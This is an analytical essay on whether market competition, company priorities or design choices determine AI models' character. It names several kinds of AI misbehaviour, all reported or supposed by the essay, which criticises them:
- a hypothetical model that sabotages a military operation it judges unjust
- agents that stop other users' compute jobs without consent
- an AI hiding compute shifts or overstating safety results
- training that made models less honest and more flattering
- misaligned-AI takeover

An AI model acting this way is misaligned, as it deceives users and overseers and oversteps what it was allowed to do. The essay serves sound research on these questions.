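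Barnett expects companies to keep selling ordinary AI products, which customers and the law shape, and he doubts that any system will stand out as the first general AI. He thinks many people who disagree imagine a later stage in which one team builds that system and gives it whatever values the team likes. If Barnett's forecast is right, people who care about AI's values should worry less about the moral virtues of leaders such as Altman and more about markets and laws.

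Barnett allows for some exceptions. Frontier AI costs so much to develop that only a few companies can do it, which makes it harder for competitors to unseat them. A government might take over development and monopolise it, or developers might become rich enough to gain great political power. He also assumes that engineers have solved the technical problems of alignment. Technical skill would still matter even if developers' values did not, because customers who want an honest assistant can't buy one until somebody knows how to build it.

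MacAskill and Davidson present a similar argument as the main objection to their own view. Competition for profit, public approval and military power limits the characters that companies can build. It may favour AIs that are as helpful as possible, AIs that never refuse a military order, and perhaps AIs that flatter their users. Alternatively, companies may let each user customise an AI's character. That would produce a lot of variety, but users rather than designers would be choosing it.

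Human instructions limit how much the remaining differences matter. If a task has a right answer that anyone can check, the AI can do little except provide or withhold it. A user determined to seize power can ignore an AI's objections, split the plan into innocent-looking tasks, or fine-tune the model until it stops objecting.

Their example is how a company divides compute between safety and capability research. An AI adviser might nudge a chief executive towards more safety research, but a human would still make the decision, probably even in a company that had automated everything else. People could set the AIs' overall direction while seeing only a tiny fraction of their work, as the heads of large companies do now with their employees.

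MacAskill and Davidson accept that these limits are serious but think designers still have plenty of room to make their own choices. How much room they have depends on what happens when a company trains a model to please its customers.

### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20, with a different personality for each.

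The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the audience had chosen. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the results for falsehoods and other harms. With text feedback, the trained models did as follows against their untrained versions:

| Setting | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Messages with false or misleading claims, before training | After training |
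|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the trained models became more persuasive and less honest, although they were instructed to be truthful. One advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone. Another raised the death toll in a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Campaign statements also became more populist, and social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

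The increases in dishonesty vary a lot. The researchers tested each model on 1,024 items in each setting. If each model wrote one message per item, Qwen produced about 32 more false social media posts after training, which is hard to attribute to chance. In sales, each model produced only three or four more misleading pitches, which chance could easily explain.

The paper's summary also overstates the trade-off in sales. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 percent gain increased deception by only 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches.

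Success did not always require dishonesty either. The Llama model's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's pitches became slightly more misleading for almost no gain in sales. El and Zou did not reward accuracy alongside popularity, so their experiment cannot show how much popularity an honest model would have to give up.

The simulated audience also never found out that a claim was false. A customer who was misled and receives a plastic watch case may return it and leave a bad review, which gives the seller a reason to be honest. But someone who reads a false death toll will probably never learn the truth. Competition is therefore likely to damage honesty most where the audience can't check what it reads or doesn't care whether it's true.

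### Why GPT-4o became a flatterer

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, caused it to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

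OpenAI's standard test results for the new model looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares how users respond to two versions of a product, the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

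This episode supports part of the argument that competition cancels design. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but a measure of what users liked overrode that guidance. This did not require any customers to leave, because OpenAI relied on users' approval both in training the model and in deciding whether to release it.

Yet within days OpenAI withdrew a model that users had seemed to like. It later promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Some of the pressure also came from users, whose feedback was one of the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend. People may enjoy one flattering answer and still object to a product that flatters them all the time.

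Experiments suggest that designers do face a temptation to make AI flatter its users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked with an AI about a conflict from their own lives. Sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People still rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

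A company that sells subscriptions wants people to come back, so results like these give it a reason to flatter them. But the participants weren't choosing between paid products, and saying they would return is weaker evidence than canceling one subscription and buying another. The experiments suggest that users push companies toward flattery, but they don't show how much business a franker company would lose.

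### How much room does the market leave?

MacAskill and Davidson's first reason for doubting the objection is that competition constrains companies only loosely. Companies with very different cultures succeed in the same market, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. Probably only a handful of companies will lead in powerful AI, and at the most important moment there may be just one, which would face none of the usual competitive pressure. AI may also advance so fast that the market has no time to eliminate traits that make only a small difference to profits.

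Arithmetic supports the point about time. Suppose an admirable trait makes a company's customer base grow 1 percent a month more slowly than its rivals'. After 18 months, the length of the dangerous period in Gan's model, its customer base would be about 17 percent smaller than if the company had kept up with them. The company would probably survive. If the trait slowed growth by 10 percent a month, the customer base would be 85 percent smaller, and investors would have stepped in long before then.

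But a company can remove an unpopular trait before it loses any customers. Before the full release, OpenAI learned from an A/B test what users liked, and a company can train on such results. The shortage of time therefore mainly protects traits that companies don't measure.

The wide differences between current models fit this explanation. Lynch and colleagues found large differences in record tampering, which competition had evidently not eliminated. However, most customers had probably never seen these differences, and a bank that learned of them might choose its supplier differently. Competition would then favour the more honest models.

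Public pressure is just as uneven. MacAskill and Davidson point out that people care intensely about whether an AI produces child sexual abuse material and hardly at all about what it says about the nature of morality. They also think the country with the best AI could be selective about the character of its military systems, because it would stay ahead anyway. That depends on the size of the lead, since a country that feared losing it within months might accept any character in systems that were effective in battle.

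Human instructions also leave more open than the objection suggests, because people often give an AI a task before they know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to vote may have only weak opinions about the candidates and about how to think through the choice. That person would accept many kinds of reply, from a direct recommendation to a set of questions about what matters to them. The AI's character determines which reply it gives, since neither the market nor the user does.

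This seems to be the best case for their view, because such requests are common and the user can't easily tell a good reply from a bad one. It also makes the designer's influence harder to justify, because a company that can move millions of undecided voters without upsetting them has a power many people would not want it to have, whatever its intentions.

### Cheap changes for rare situations

Some improvements may cost a company almost nothing. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of a constitutional crisis in which the branches of government disagree about whether an order is legal while AI systems run military logistics and police communications. Such crises are so rare that customers hardly ever choose an AI for how it would behave in one, but its behaviour could affect who ends up in power. Users might also be mildly annoyed when an AI encourages them to reflect on their values,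 but not enough to switch to another AI.

These changes do little commercial harm only if they rarely interfere with ordinary work. Suppose a model handles a billion requests a day and its developers train it to refuse to help with coups. If the training also makes it wrongly refuse one ordinary request in 100,000, it turns away about 10,000 requests a day, which the company could probably tolerate. If it wrongly refuses one in 1,000, it turns away about a million a day, and rivals will advertise that their models don't. Competition therefore makes it more valuable to know how to train a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing ordinary ones.

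Because customers are indifferent to the trait, they also won't notice or complain if it disappears. A company could easily remove it by accident when training a new version on commercial tasks, much as the shipping model of Baines and colleagues lost its principles. The company would discover the loss only if it kept testing for a situation that almost never arises, and whether it pays for those tests depends on its priorities.

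Some buyers do think about rare situations in advance. Most people who use an AI for spreadsheets will never ask what it would do during a coup, but a defence ministry is likely to ask before it signs a contract. The ministry may want the AI to follow its orders in the same situations where the designers most wanted the AI to refuse. Design choices about rare situations are therefore least protected from customer pressure when the customer is an army or a government, and these are the customers best placed to seize power.

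### Habits that outlast the first products

Customer demand also depends on what people have come to expect. People don't yet have firm views about how AI should behave, and MacAskill and Davidson think more than one set of expectations could become stable. People who get used to AIs with ethical commitments may be horrified when one helps somebody do something unethical, but if they get used to AIs that simply extend the user's will, they may see any objection as a fault. Companies would then build AIs that help with anything legal.

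An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a company loses 3 points of profit on each customer who expects an ethical AI and gets an obedient one, and 2 points on each customer who expects an obedient AI and gets one that objects. It earns more from an ethical AI if more than 40 percent of its customers expect one. If half of customers do at the start, companies build ethical AIs, more people come to expect them, and building them becomes a safer choice every year. If only 30 percent do, the same process leads to obedient AIs.

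Early design choices matter a lot in this example, even though every company maximises profit. Stronger competition could still overturn the result. If a rival's obedient AI becomes so useful that each disappointed customer who wanted obedience loses a company 9 points instead of 2, companies will build ethical AIs only if more than 75 percent of customers expect them. If 60 percent expected them, which was enough before, the market would now drift towards obedient AIs.

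MacAskill and Davidson describe several ways early choices can persist. Public opinion about a technology can change greatly, as it did with nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition. It also influences regulation, which is hard to reverse. Staff may resist changing how they work. Companies collect training data from existing products, and one generation of AI helps develop the next. People will also form relationships with AIs as assistants, therapists and friends, and may adopt some of the AIs' ethical views.

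Norms could also affect how far users can override an AI's character. The public might criticise companies that let customers fine-tune away a model's ethical limits, or it might accept the practice as normal. If the public accepts it, a well-designed character would be little more than a default setting that customers could change.

Researchers have tested the effect of training data more directly than the other effects. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that the reputation of one generation of AI models might influence how the next behaves, though OpenAI's similar experiment gives less reason to expect this of agents. There is even less evidence about the public's expectations, because most people have used these systems for only a few years.

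Path-dependence can also preserve bad choices, so one careless product that becomes popular first could have a lasting effect. The participants who trusted flattering answers more and wanted to return for others could be the start of a market in which users would see frankness as poor service.

### When a powerful customer objects

Governments will care more about AI character as AI becomes more capable. The US government would not accept an AI that might try to overthrow it, and China's leaders would not want other countries' military AIs to help overthrow theirs. MacAskill and Davidson expect people in power to make such demands chaotically unless companies discuss them in advance. They propose *compromise alignment*, in which companies would find principles that a broad coalition of powerful groups could accept, get those groups' agreement early, and ideally let them verify that the AIs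 follow the principles.

In one of their examples, a military uses a model with an exemplary character in a controversial operation. The model reasonably concludes that the operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the model's developer of building an ideological weapon, and the military switches to a competitor's AI that simply follows instructions. In the better version, the model follows clear public rules, developed with both political parties, about when it will help the military. The model helps with the operation, and the developer keeps its influence.

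Anthropic's dispute with the US government began without any sabotage, when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers considered a threat to the security of what the government buys.

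The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

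The dispute confirms that a powerful customer may punish a company for limits it dislikes, even if the limits cover only a few uses. But it does not show that such a customer can decide how every AI behaves. Anthropic took the government to court, remained one of the leading AI companies, and was preparing a share sale. It could withstand a conflict with the Pentagon partly because it had many other customers. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

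However, keeping Claude's restrictions may have done little to change what the military does. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a company that accepts its terms, the restrictions affect only which supplier gets the contract. Competition can therefore cancel a design choice's effect even when the company sticks with it. The restrictions would have more effect if Claude were much better than the alternatives, or if every leading company insisted on the same ones.

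The case strengthens the argument for negotiating compromise alignment early, because these demands came while AI was still far from able to overthrow a government. It also weakens the argument, because a compromise needs a government willing to accept some limits, and this one was not. Rules written with both parties might have seemed less like a private company's veto over military policy, and so been easier to accept.

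The majority's reasoning creates a further difficulty, because any company that trains a model can influence it, including one that promises a completely obedient model. A government that sees this influence as a danger will want proof that the model follows the agreed rules and that its developer can't secretly change them. MacAskill and Davidson's requirement that outsiders be able to verify the AI's behaviour would then matter more than the wording of the principles.

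Verification would matter between countries too. In another of their examples, one country is six months ahead in AI, and its rival fears that the leader's AI will help depose the rival's government. If nobody knows how that AI would respond to such an order, the rival threatens to attack data centres. If the two governments have negotiated a constitution for both countries' AIs and can verify that the AIs follow it, the rival has less reason to panic. Design would then reduce the competition, but only if the rival believed the test results.

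### Who divides the compute in an automated company?

None of this directly answers the example about compute, because a chief executive can ignore an AI's advice and cut the safety budget. The example would be somewhat weaker if AI systems began to make these decisions themselves, and AI companies are automating their research quickly.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from 1 percent in March. By August, AI was collaborating with people on more than 90 percent of the work. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

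This growth doesn't mean that Claude is close to setting the budget. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic compares AI's progress to an employee's career. Junior staff carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced staff choose how to reach a given goal, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, but Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement when choosing goals. The company's leaders, who rank above even its most senior researchers, decide how to divide compute between safety and capability.

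AI can still change how a company uses its compute without deciding the total for each purpose. Suppose AI leads the work that uses a quarter of research compute, and its character makes it propose using an extra tenth of that compute for safety experiments. If people approve the proposals, 2.5 percent of research compute moves to safety. That would be a substantial change at Anthropic, where safety work used about 6 percent in the July sample week.

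One figure from Reuters might be a sign of such an effect. Reuters reported that safety's share rose to 12 percent for research that AI carried out itself, but EconoTimes took the 12 percent to be the share of research compute used by AI-led work. Even if Reuters is right, people may have assigned more safety projects to AI. The figure would be evidence about Claude's character only if Claude had chosen the projects.

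Leaders could also reverse any shift they disliked. Growth in the share of compute spent on safety would show up in the compute figures that Anthropic publishes. An AI that hid such a shift would be misaligned, and its developers would have good reason to train it differently. Proposing changes openly is a more legitimate form of influence, but leaders can refuse the proposals.

Character could matter more for the quality of the research. If two companies give the same amount of compute to safety, but one company's AI reports failed tests honestly and the other's overstates its success, the first company will learn more. In Gan's model, more productive safety research lowers the risk even though competing companies speed up in response. MacAskill and Davidson's objection may therefore be right about who sets the safety share but leave out much of AI's effect on the results.

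People have limited ways to check that work. Reuters reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A screening system checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. Such a system may catch an agent that tries to delete a database, but an agent's badly designed safety experiment would probably look like normal work.

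AI's share of the work could grow quickly. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. As the share grows, leaders will rely more on AI for the evidence behind their decisions. A chief executive who keeps full authority over the budget could still choose badly if every report on the safety programme came from AI systems trained to please.

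### Would character training work on superintelligence?

All four replies depend on developers being able to give an AI roughly the character they intend. Some critics of MacAskill and Davidson's essay doubt that present methods will work on superintelligence, and think the essay has too little about the possibility that these methods fail. One critic has some hope of influencing models that are not vastly superhuman, but expects little from Anthropic's approach in the long run. This critic finds Claude much nicer to talk to than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but sees no clear difference in how well the two behave when writing code. The critic suspects that companies apply far more training pressure to coding than to character.

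If so, competition could weaken character without anyone deciding to. Customers pay for working code, so companies reward it repeatedly in training, which could weaken the effects of a smaller amount of character training. In experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, rewards for harmful answers overcame a written constitution, which shows that this can happen in an extreme case.

Davidson replied that the work needs only some predictable link between the character developers aim for and the one they get, not a complete solution to alignment. He agreed that the essay should have said more clearly that the work is less valuable if alignment is very hard. He puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 10 percent, so he gives a lot of weight to futures in which developers at least partly succeed.

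Davidson also doesn't expect today's choices to determine the character of superintelligence directly, because he thinks slightly superhuman AIs will redo the work of shaping it. He expects most of the benefit to come earlier, while AIs only somewhat better than people influence who controls the technology, how many companies survive and how well institutions work. For example, honest AIs that people trust could tell the public how large the risk of misalignment is. People might then put more effort into reducing it or agree to pause AI development.

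That example depends on people acting on what they hear. The leaders of several AI companies already say publicly that the technology is dangerous, but they keep developing it. Better information would help most if they or their governments were unsure about the danger. It would help much less if they were already convinced of the danger but afraid to slow down alone.

MacAskill and Davidson also think that choosing an AI's character well could make a takeover less likely. Some characters may be easier to instil, such as one with a general dislike of AIs holding power. Others may be safe even if training only partly succeeds, because an AI with several independent safety traits, such as honesty and deference to people, may keep some when others fail. An AI with the wrong goals might still cooperate if it disliked risk.

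Aversion to risk could let developers secure a misaligned AI's cooperation with a smaller offer. Suppose the AI has a 1 percent chance of seizing resources worth 1,000 units and gets nothing if it fails. If it cares only about the average payoff, the attempt is worth 10 units, and developers would have to offer more than that. If it instead values resources by their square root, the attempt has a value of 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, the same as a guaranteed 0.1 units. Developers could then offer about a hundredth as much, if the AI believed their promise. This advantage shrinks as the AI becomes more likely to succeed, and a superintelligence might be nearly certain to succeed.

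Companies may not want every trait that would make AI safer. *Myopia*, a lack of concern for anything beyond the near future, could stop an AI from planning a takeover. One critic objected that myopia is technically difficult to instil and goes against AI companies' economic incentives. Davidson doubted that it is difficult to instil but agreed about the incentives. A myopic AI would be poorly suited to running a year-long research project, so a company that could build one would still have a commercial reason not to.

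## When does each factor dominate?

Davidson and the critics of his essay agree that shaping an AI's character is worth less if alignment is very hard. The difficulty of alignment also affects how much competition and company priorities matter, because it determines whether one company's extra effort can make its systems safe or whether only slower progress everywhere would help.

### How hard is alignment?

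Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, the safety methods available in 2023 are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

An invented example shows how the scenarios change what matters. Suppose dangerous systems will arrive in 18 months, and that at the present rate safety researchers need 6 months, 30 months or 20 years to learn how to align them:

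| Work needed at the present rate | Finished at the present rate | Finished at double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months early | 15 months early |
| 30 months | 12 months late | 3 months early |
| 20 years | 18.5 years late | 8.5 years late |

Company priorities matter most in the middle row, where doubling the effort turns failure into success. Doubling it is still difficult, since doubling the speed of learning takes nine times as much compute in Gan's model. In the bottom row, no company can do enough by itself. Everyone would have to wait at least eight and a half years, and a company that stopped alone would leave its rivals to build the same dangerous systems.

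If alignment is easy, companies get roughly the character they aim for, so their choice of character matters more. Anthropic expected the main risks in that case to be misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. An obedient AI that helps a general plan a coup is one such risk, and aligning it more closely with the general's wishes would increase the danger.

Leaders have to choose before they know which scenario they are in. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It planned to warn others if the evidence pointed to a pessimistic scenario, and perhaps to support halting AI progress. One critic objected that the scenarios call for conflicting policies, because building stronger models quickly does little harm if alignment is easy but is very risky if alignment is nearly impossible.

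Competition also makes it harder to find out whether alignment has succeeded. In 2025, alignment researchers at Anthropic wrote that they were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know whether they had succeeded. Their reasons included competition in the industry and a lack of regulation.

### Staying within the safe range

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a simple model that can include all three factors. Each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a *safety range*, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range.

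Three abilities keep a developer within the safe range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation lets the developer find its limit, and capability restraint stops the developer from going past it. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime and a weak flashlight for spotting it, and they can stand still until the path is clear.

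Design choices fall mainly under safety progress, which includes controlling an AI's motivations and limiting its opportunities to misbehave. Company priorities determine how much a developer spends on expanding the range of capabilities it can handle safely, how honestly it looks for the limit of that range, and whether it stops there. Competition pushes developers to build more capable AI and gives them more to lose by stopping.

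When there are several developers, the most advanced one isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Suppose company A's frontier is at 8 on an invented capability scale and its safety range extends to 9, while company B's frontier is at 7 and its range extends to 5. B is less advanced than A but well outside its safety range. Slowing A down would not make B safer, but if A published methods that raised B's range to 7, both companies would be safe, at least until one of them advanced again.

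The model simplifies a lot, as Carlsmith acknowledges. It represents capability as a single number and safety as yes or no. A developer that knows a safe method may still choose an unsafe one. The model also doesn't show how strong competitive pressure is or when a developer can resist it.

### When does competition leave a choice?

Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, studied a general version of that question in academic research on technological determinism published in 2015. Historians of technology had argued that a new technology only opens a door and that people decide whether to walk through. Dafoe replied in an 80,000 Hours interview that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or risk losing their resources to that group.

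His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and for about 200 years Japan did without a technology that European armies relied on. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, showed what they could do, and promised to return with more. Within about 15 years Japan had a new government committed to modernising.

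Japan could choose to go without guns for so long because the sea protected it. On the Asian steppe, a country without guns would have faced hostile neighbours much sooner. A monopoly or a long lead also gives people room to keep arrangements that are not the most competitive, until the disadvantage grows too large.

The theory also explains why competition can be strong without being visible. Companies and governments imagine what would happen if they fell behind and change their plans before it does, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and seeing which ones crash. A researcher who sits in on meetings will therefore see people choosing freely according to their ideas, while one who compares whole industries over decades will see them all converge, and both may be right about what they observed.

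For AI, this implies that competition should largely fix the traits that bring money or military strength, such as speed, cost and skill at coding, but leave much more freedom over traits that bring neither. Dafoe thinks many claims of path-dependence in technology, where early choices have lasting effects, are probably overstated. He says the winning path often had better costs and benefits, and more early investment in an alternative would probably not have changed the result. This weakens MacAskill and Davidson's argument about early habits where one kind of AI is clearly more profitable, but hardly affects it where the alternatives are about equally profitable.

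### Can obedient systems still cause a disaster?

Some researchers think competition could lead to disaster even if every AI does what its user wants. The AI researcher Andrew Critch set out this view in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his central story, companies buy software that automates management. Those that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly all automate. The automated companies trade with one another faster and faster, in ways regulators can't follow, and supply people with such cheap goods that nobody can prove in court that the companies do harm. Eventually people realise that the companies no longer serve them, but by then they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

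Critch retells the story twice, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks and regulators trying harder to keep up. In the second retelling, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries follow or lose influence. The ending is the same each time because the pressure to produce does not depend on who takes which step.

Critch compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one member to stay away. Similarly, making one company's AI safer, or shutting that company down, might achieve less than changing the conditions under which all companies compete. He still wants both kinds of work, and thinks AI systems should have strong preferences against pushing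 people aside.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument. According to the summary in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), competition and failures of coordination lead people to rely more and more on AI, until institutions no longer respond to human feedback or control. This can happen without any AI seizing power, and each step may look sensible to the person who takes it.

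If these arguments are right, competition could ruin the outcome even if alignment is easy, because a company could build exactly the AI its customers asked for and still help bring about a world none of them wanted.

### Separate agents and a shared resource

An experiment on a much smaller scale tested one premise of this argument, that a group can do badly even when each agent serves its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all users with a team that had a separate agent for each user, across five models and 77 scenarios in which users had to share a scarce resource.

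In the scenarios about computing, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight on a common budget too small for all of them. Other agents shared a queue for merging code before a release, or a fully booked clinic's calendar. These are the average results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with separate agents that could send each other messages:

| Shared resource | What the score measures | One shared agent (Opus / Sonnet) | Separate agents (Opus / Sonnet) |
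|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code release | Value of merged code, compared with the best possible plan | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the remaining scenarios, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request. The shared agent fulfilled that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

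Much of the trouble looked more like poor teamwork than rivalry. As computing teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the group bookings, the agent placing the order had almost always been sent the special request, but often committed before receiving it.

OpenAI's and Qwen's models stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The teams usually scored higher in runs where this happened. An agent that takes computing time from a colleague's unimportant job may help the group, though the colleague would probably disagree.

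The researchers also found ways to improve the teams' results. Three extra instructions raised the clinic teams' success rate to 95 percent with Opus 5 and 92 percent with Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than the shared agent's, though a shared agent might also have improved with the same instructions. In group bookings, a software rule stopped agents from checking out before they had read their messages. When the researchers reran the bookings that Opus 5 teams had failed, 73 percent succeeded with the rule, compared with 46 percent without it.

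The experiment therefore supports Critch's premise, because the same model did worse when the researchers divided the work by user. It also gives a reason for optimism, because they could often fix the problem with better design. But the fix needs someone who can impose it, such as an office manager who adds a rule to a booking system, and nobody can do that for every company in a market. The agents also couldn't go bankrupt or put one another out of business, so the experiment provides little evidence about the selection pressure in Critch's story.

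Similar agents can also do badly together when none of them gains from it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a simulation in which 50 GPT agents each chose a road. A one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made them crowd onto the same road, and their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The agents were copies of one model and had all drawn the same wrong conclusion. Competition cannot explain the result, because each agent was acting against its own interest.

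A small change can make copies of a model behave differently from one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving each of nine Gemini agents a different number raised their average from 5.0 to 7.25 completed jobs out of eight. Giving all nine the same number made little difference. The method had no effect on Anthropic's Haiku, whose agents all chose the same option every time.

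### Replies to the structural argument

Some critics think Critch's story is about ordinary misalignment after all. They argue that a company that maximises production while its shareholders starve is not doing what the shareholders want. An automated chief executive that served them would explain what was happening and help them look for a way out.

Critch answers that the board would already have told the AI not to stop and ask. Every consultation slows the company down, so a board that fears its rivals orders fewer, even after being warned that the company will drift from what the board wants. The AI obeys throughout, and the fault lies in the boards' failure to agree to slow down together, which each of them would prefer.

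Another reply is that competition determines how much companies produce and reinvest, not what people do with the proceeds. A fully automated, highly efficient company can still pay its owners, and doing so may slow its growth only slightly. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows 10 percent a year, while another gives 5 percent of its returns to people and grows 9.5 percent. After 20 years, the second company is only about 9 percent smaller than the first. If AI made the economy double every year, giving away the same share would leave it about 40 percent smaller after 20 years. The smaller company may still survive if courts protect its property, but it may not if the larger one can take what it wants by force.

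Critch agrees that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worries that in the early years, companies that care only about growth might quickly overtake the rest. So the disagreement is partly about how fast growth will be and whether laws will remain in force through it.

Capable AI might also help people negotiate. If each AI serves its owner well, and an agreement would benefit all the owners, the AIs have reason to find one. Critch doubts that this will happen without much more research on bargaining, and antitrust law already makes some agreements between companies harder. This argument is more convincing for a problem people notice early than for one they notice only after they depend on the companies causing it.

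These replies make extinction through obedient AI seem far from inevitable, but they all depend on something that limits competition, such as secure property, a bargain or time to notice. The structural argument is strong where those limits are missing.

### Six conditions

A company that is well ahead can slow down without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. With a 12-month lead, it can gain 12 extra months for safety work, either by stopping for one year or by working at half speed for two. Its leaders' priorities then matter a great deal, because they determine whether the company uses its lead this way. The design of its systems also matters a great deal, because there are few alternatives to them. When the lead is only a few weeks, the company has almost no room to slow down, and competition matters more. If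 companies race to build a lead they can burn later, they may all end up without one.

Which factor dominates depends partly on how much competitiveness a company loses by using a safety method. If the loss is almost nothing, most companies will adopt the method once it exists, so the main task is to invent it and design matters most. If the loss is moderate, adoption depends on how careful a company's leaders are. If the loss would cripple the company, competition will force it to drop the method or drive it out of business. Engineers can only partly control the size of the loss. For example, Carlsmith treats the competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI's reasoning readable to people as a fact of nature, and nobody yet knows how large that loss will be in much stronger systems.

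Competition rewards or punishes traits that customers notice and care about, while design and company priorities matter more for traits customers can't see. Customers may also see only a trait's benefits. For example, a researcher whose agent stops a colleague's jobs finds the work finished in the morning and may recommend the agent to others. The colleague is another company's customer or doesn't buy such a product at all. Competition then favours the harmful trait, even if the buyer is well informed about the product.

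Designers have more freedom over how an AI behaves in rare situations, because customers never expect to need that behaviour. In Dafoe's terms, competition doesn't select for or against such a trait until the situation arises. Company priorities matter too, because testing for these situations costs money and brings in no sales.

**Competition matters less when someone can enforce a common rule.** A rule that binds every competitor removes much of the reason to rush. Design choices then matter more for outcomes that a limit on the pace of development doesn't affect, such as whether an AI flatters its users or obeys orders to help with a coup.

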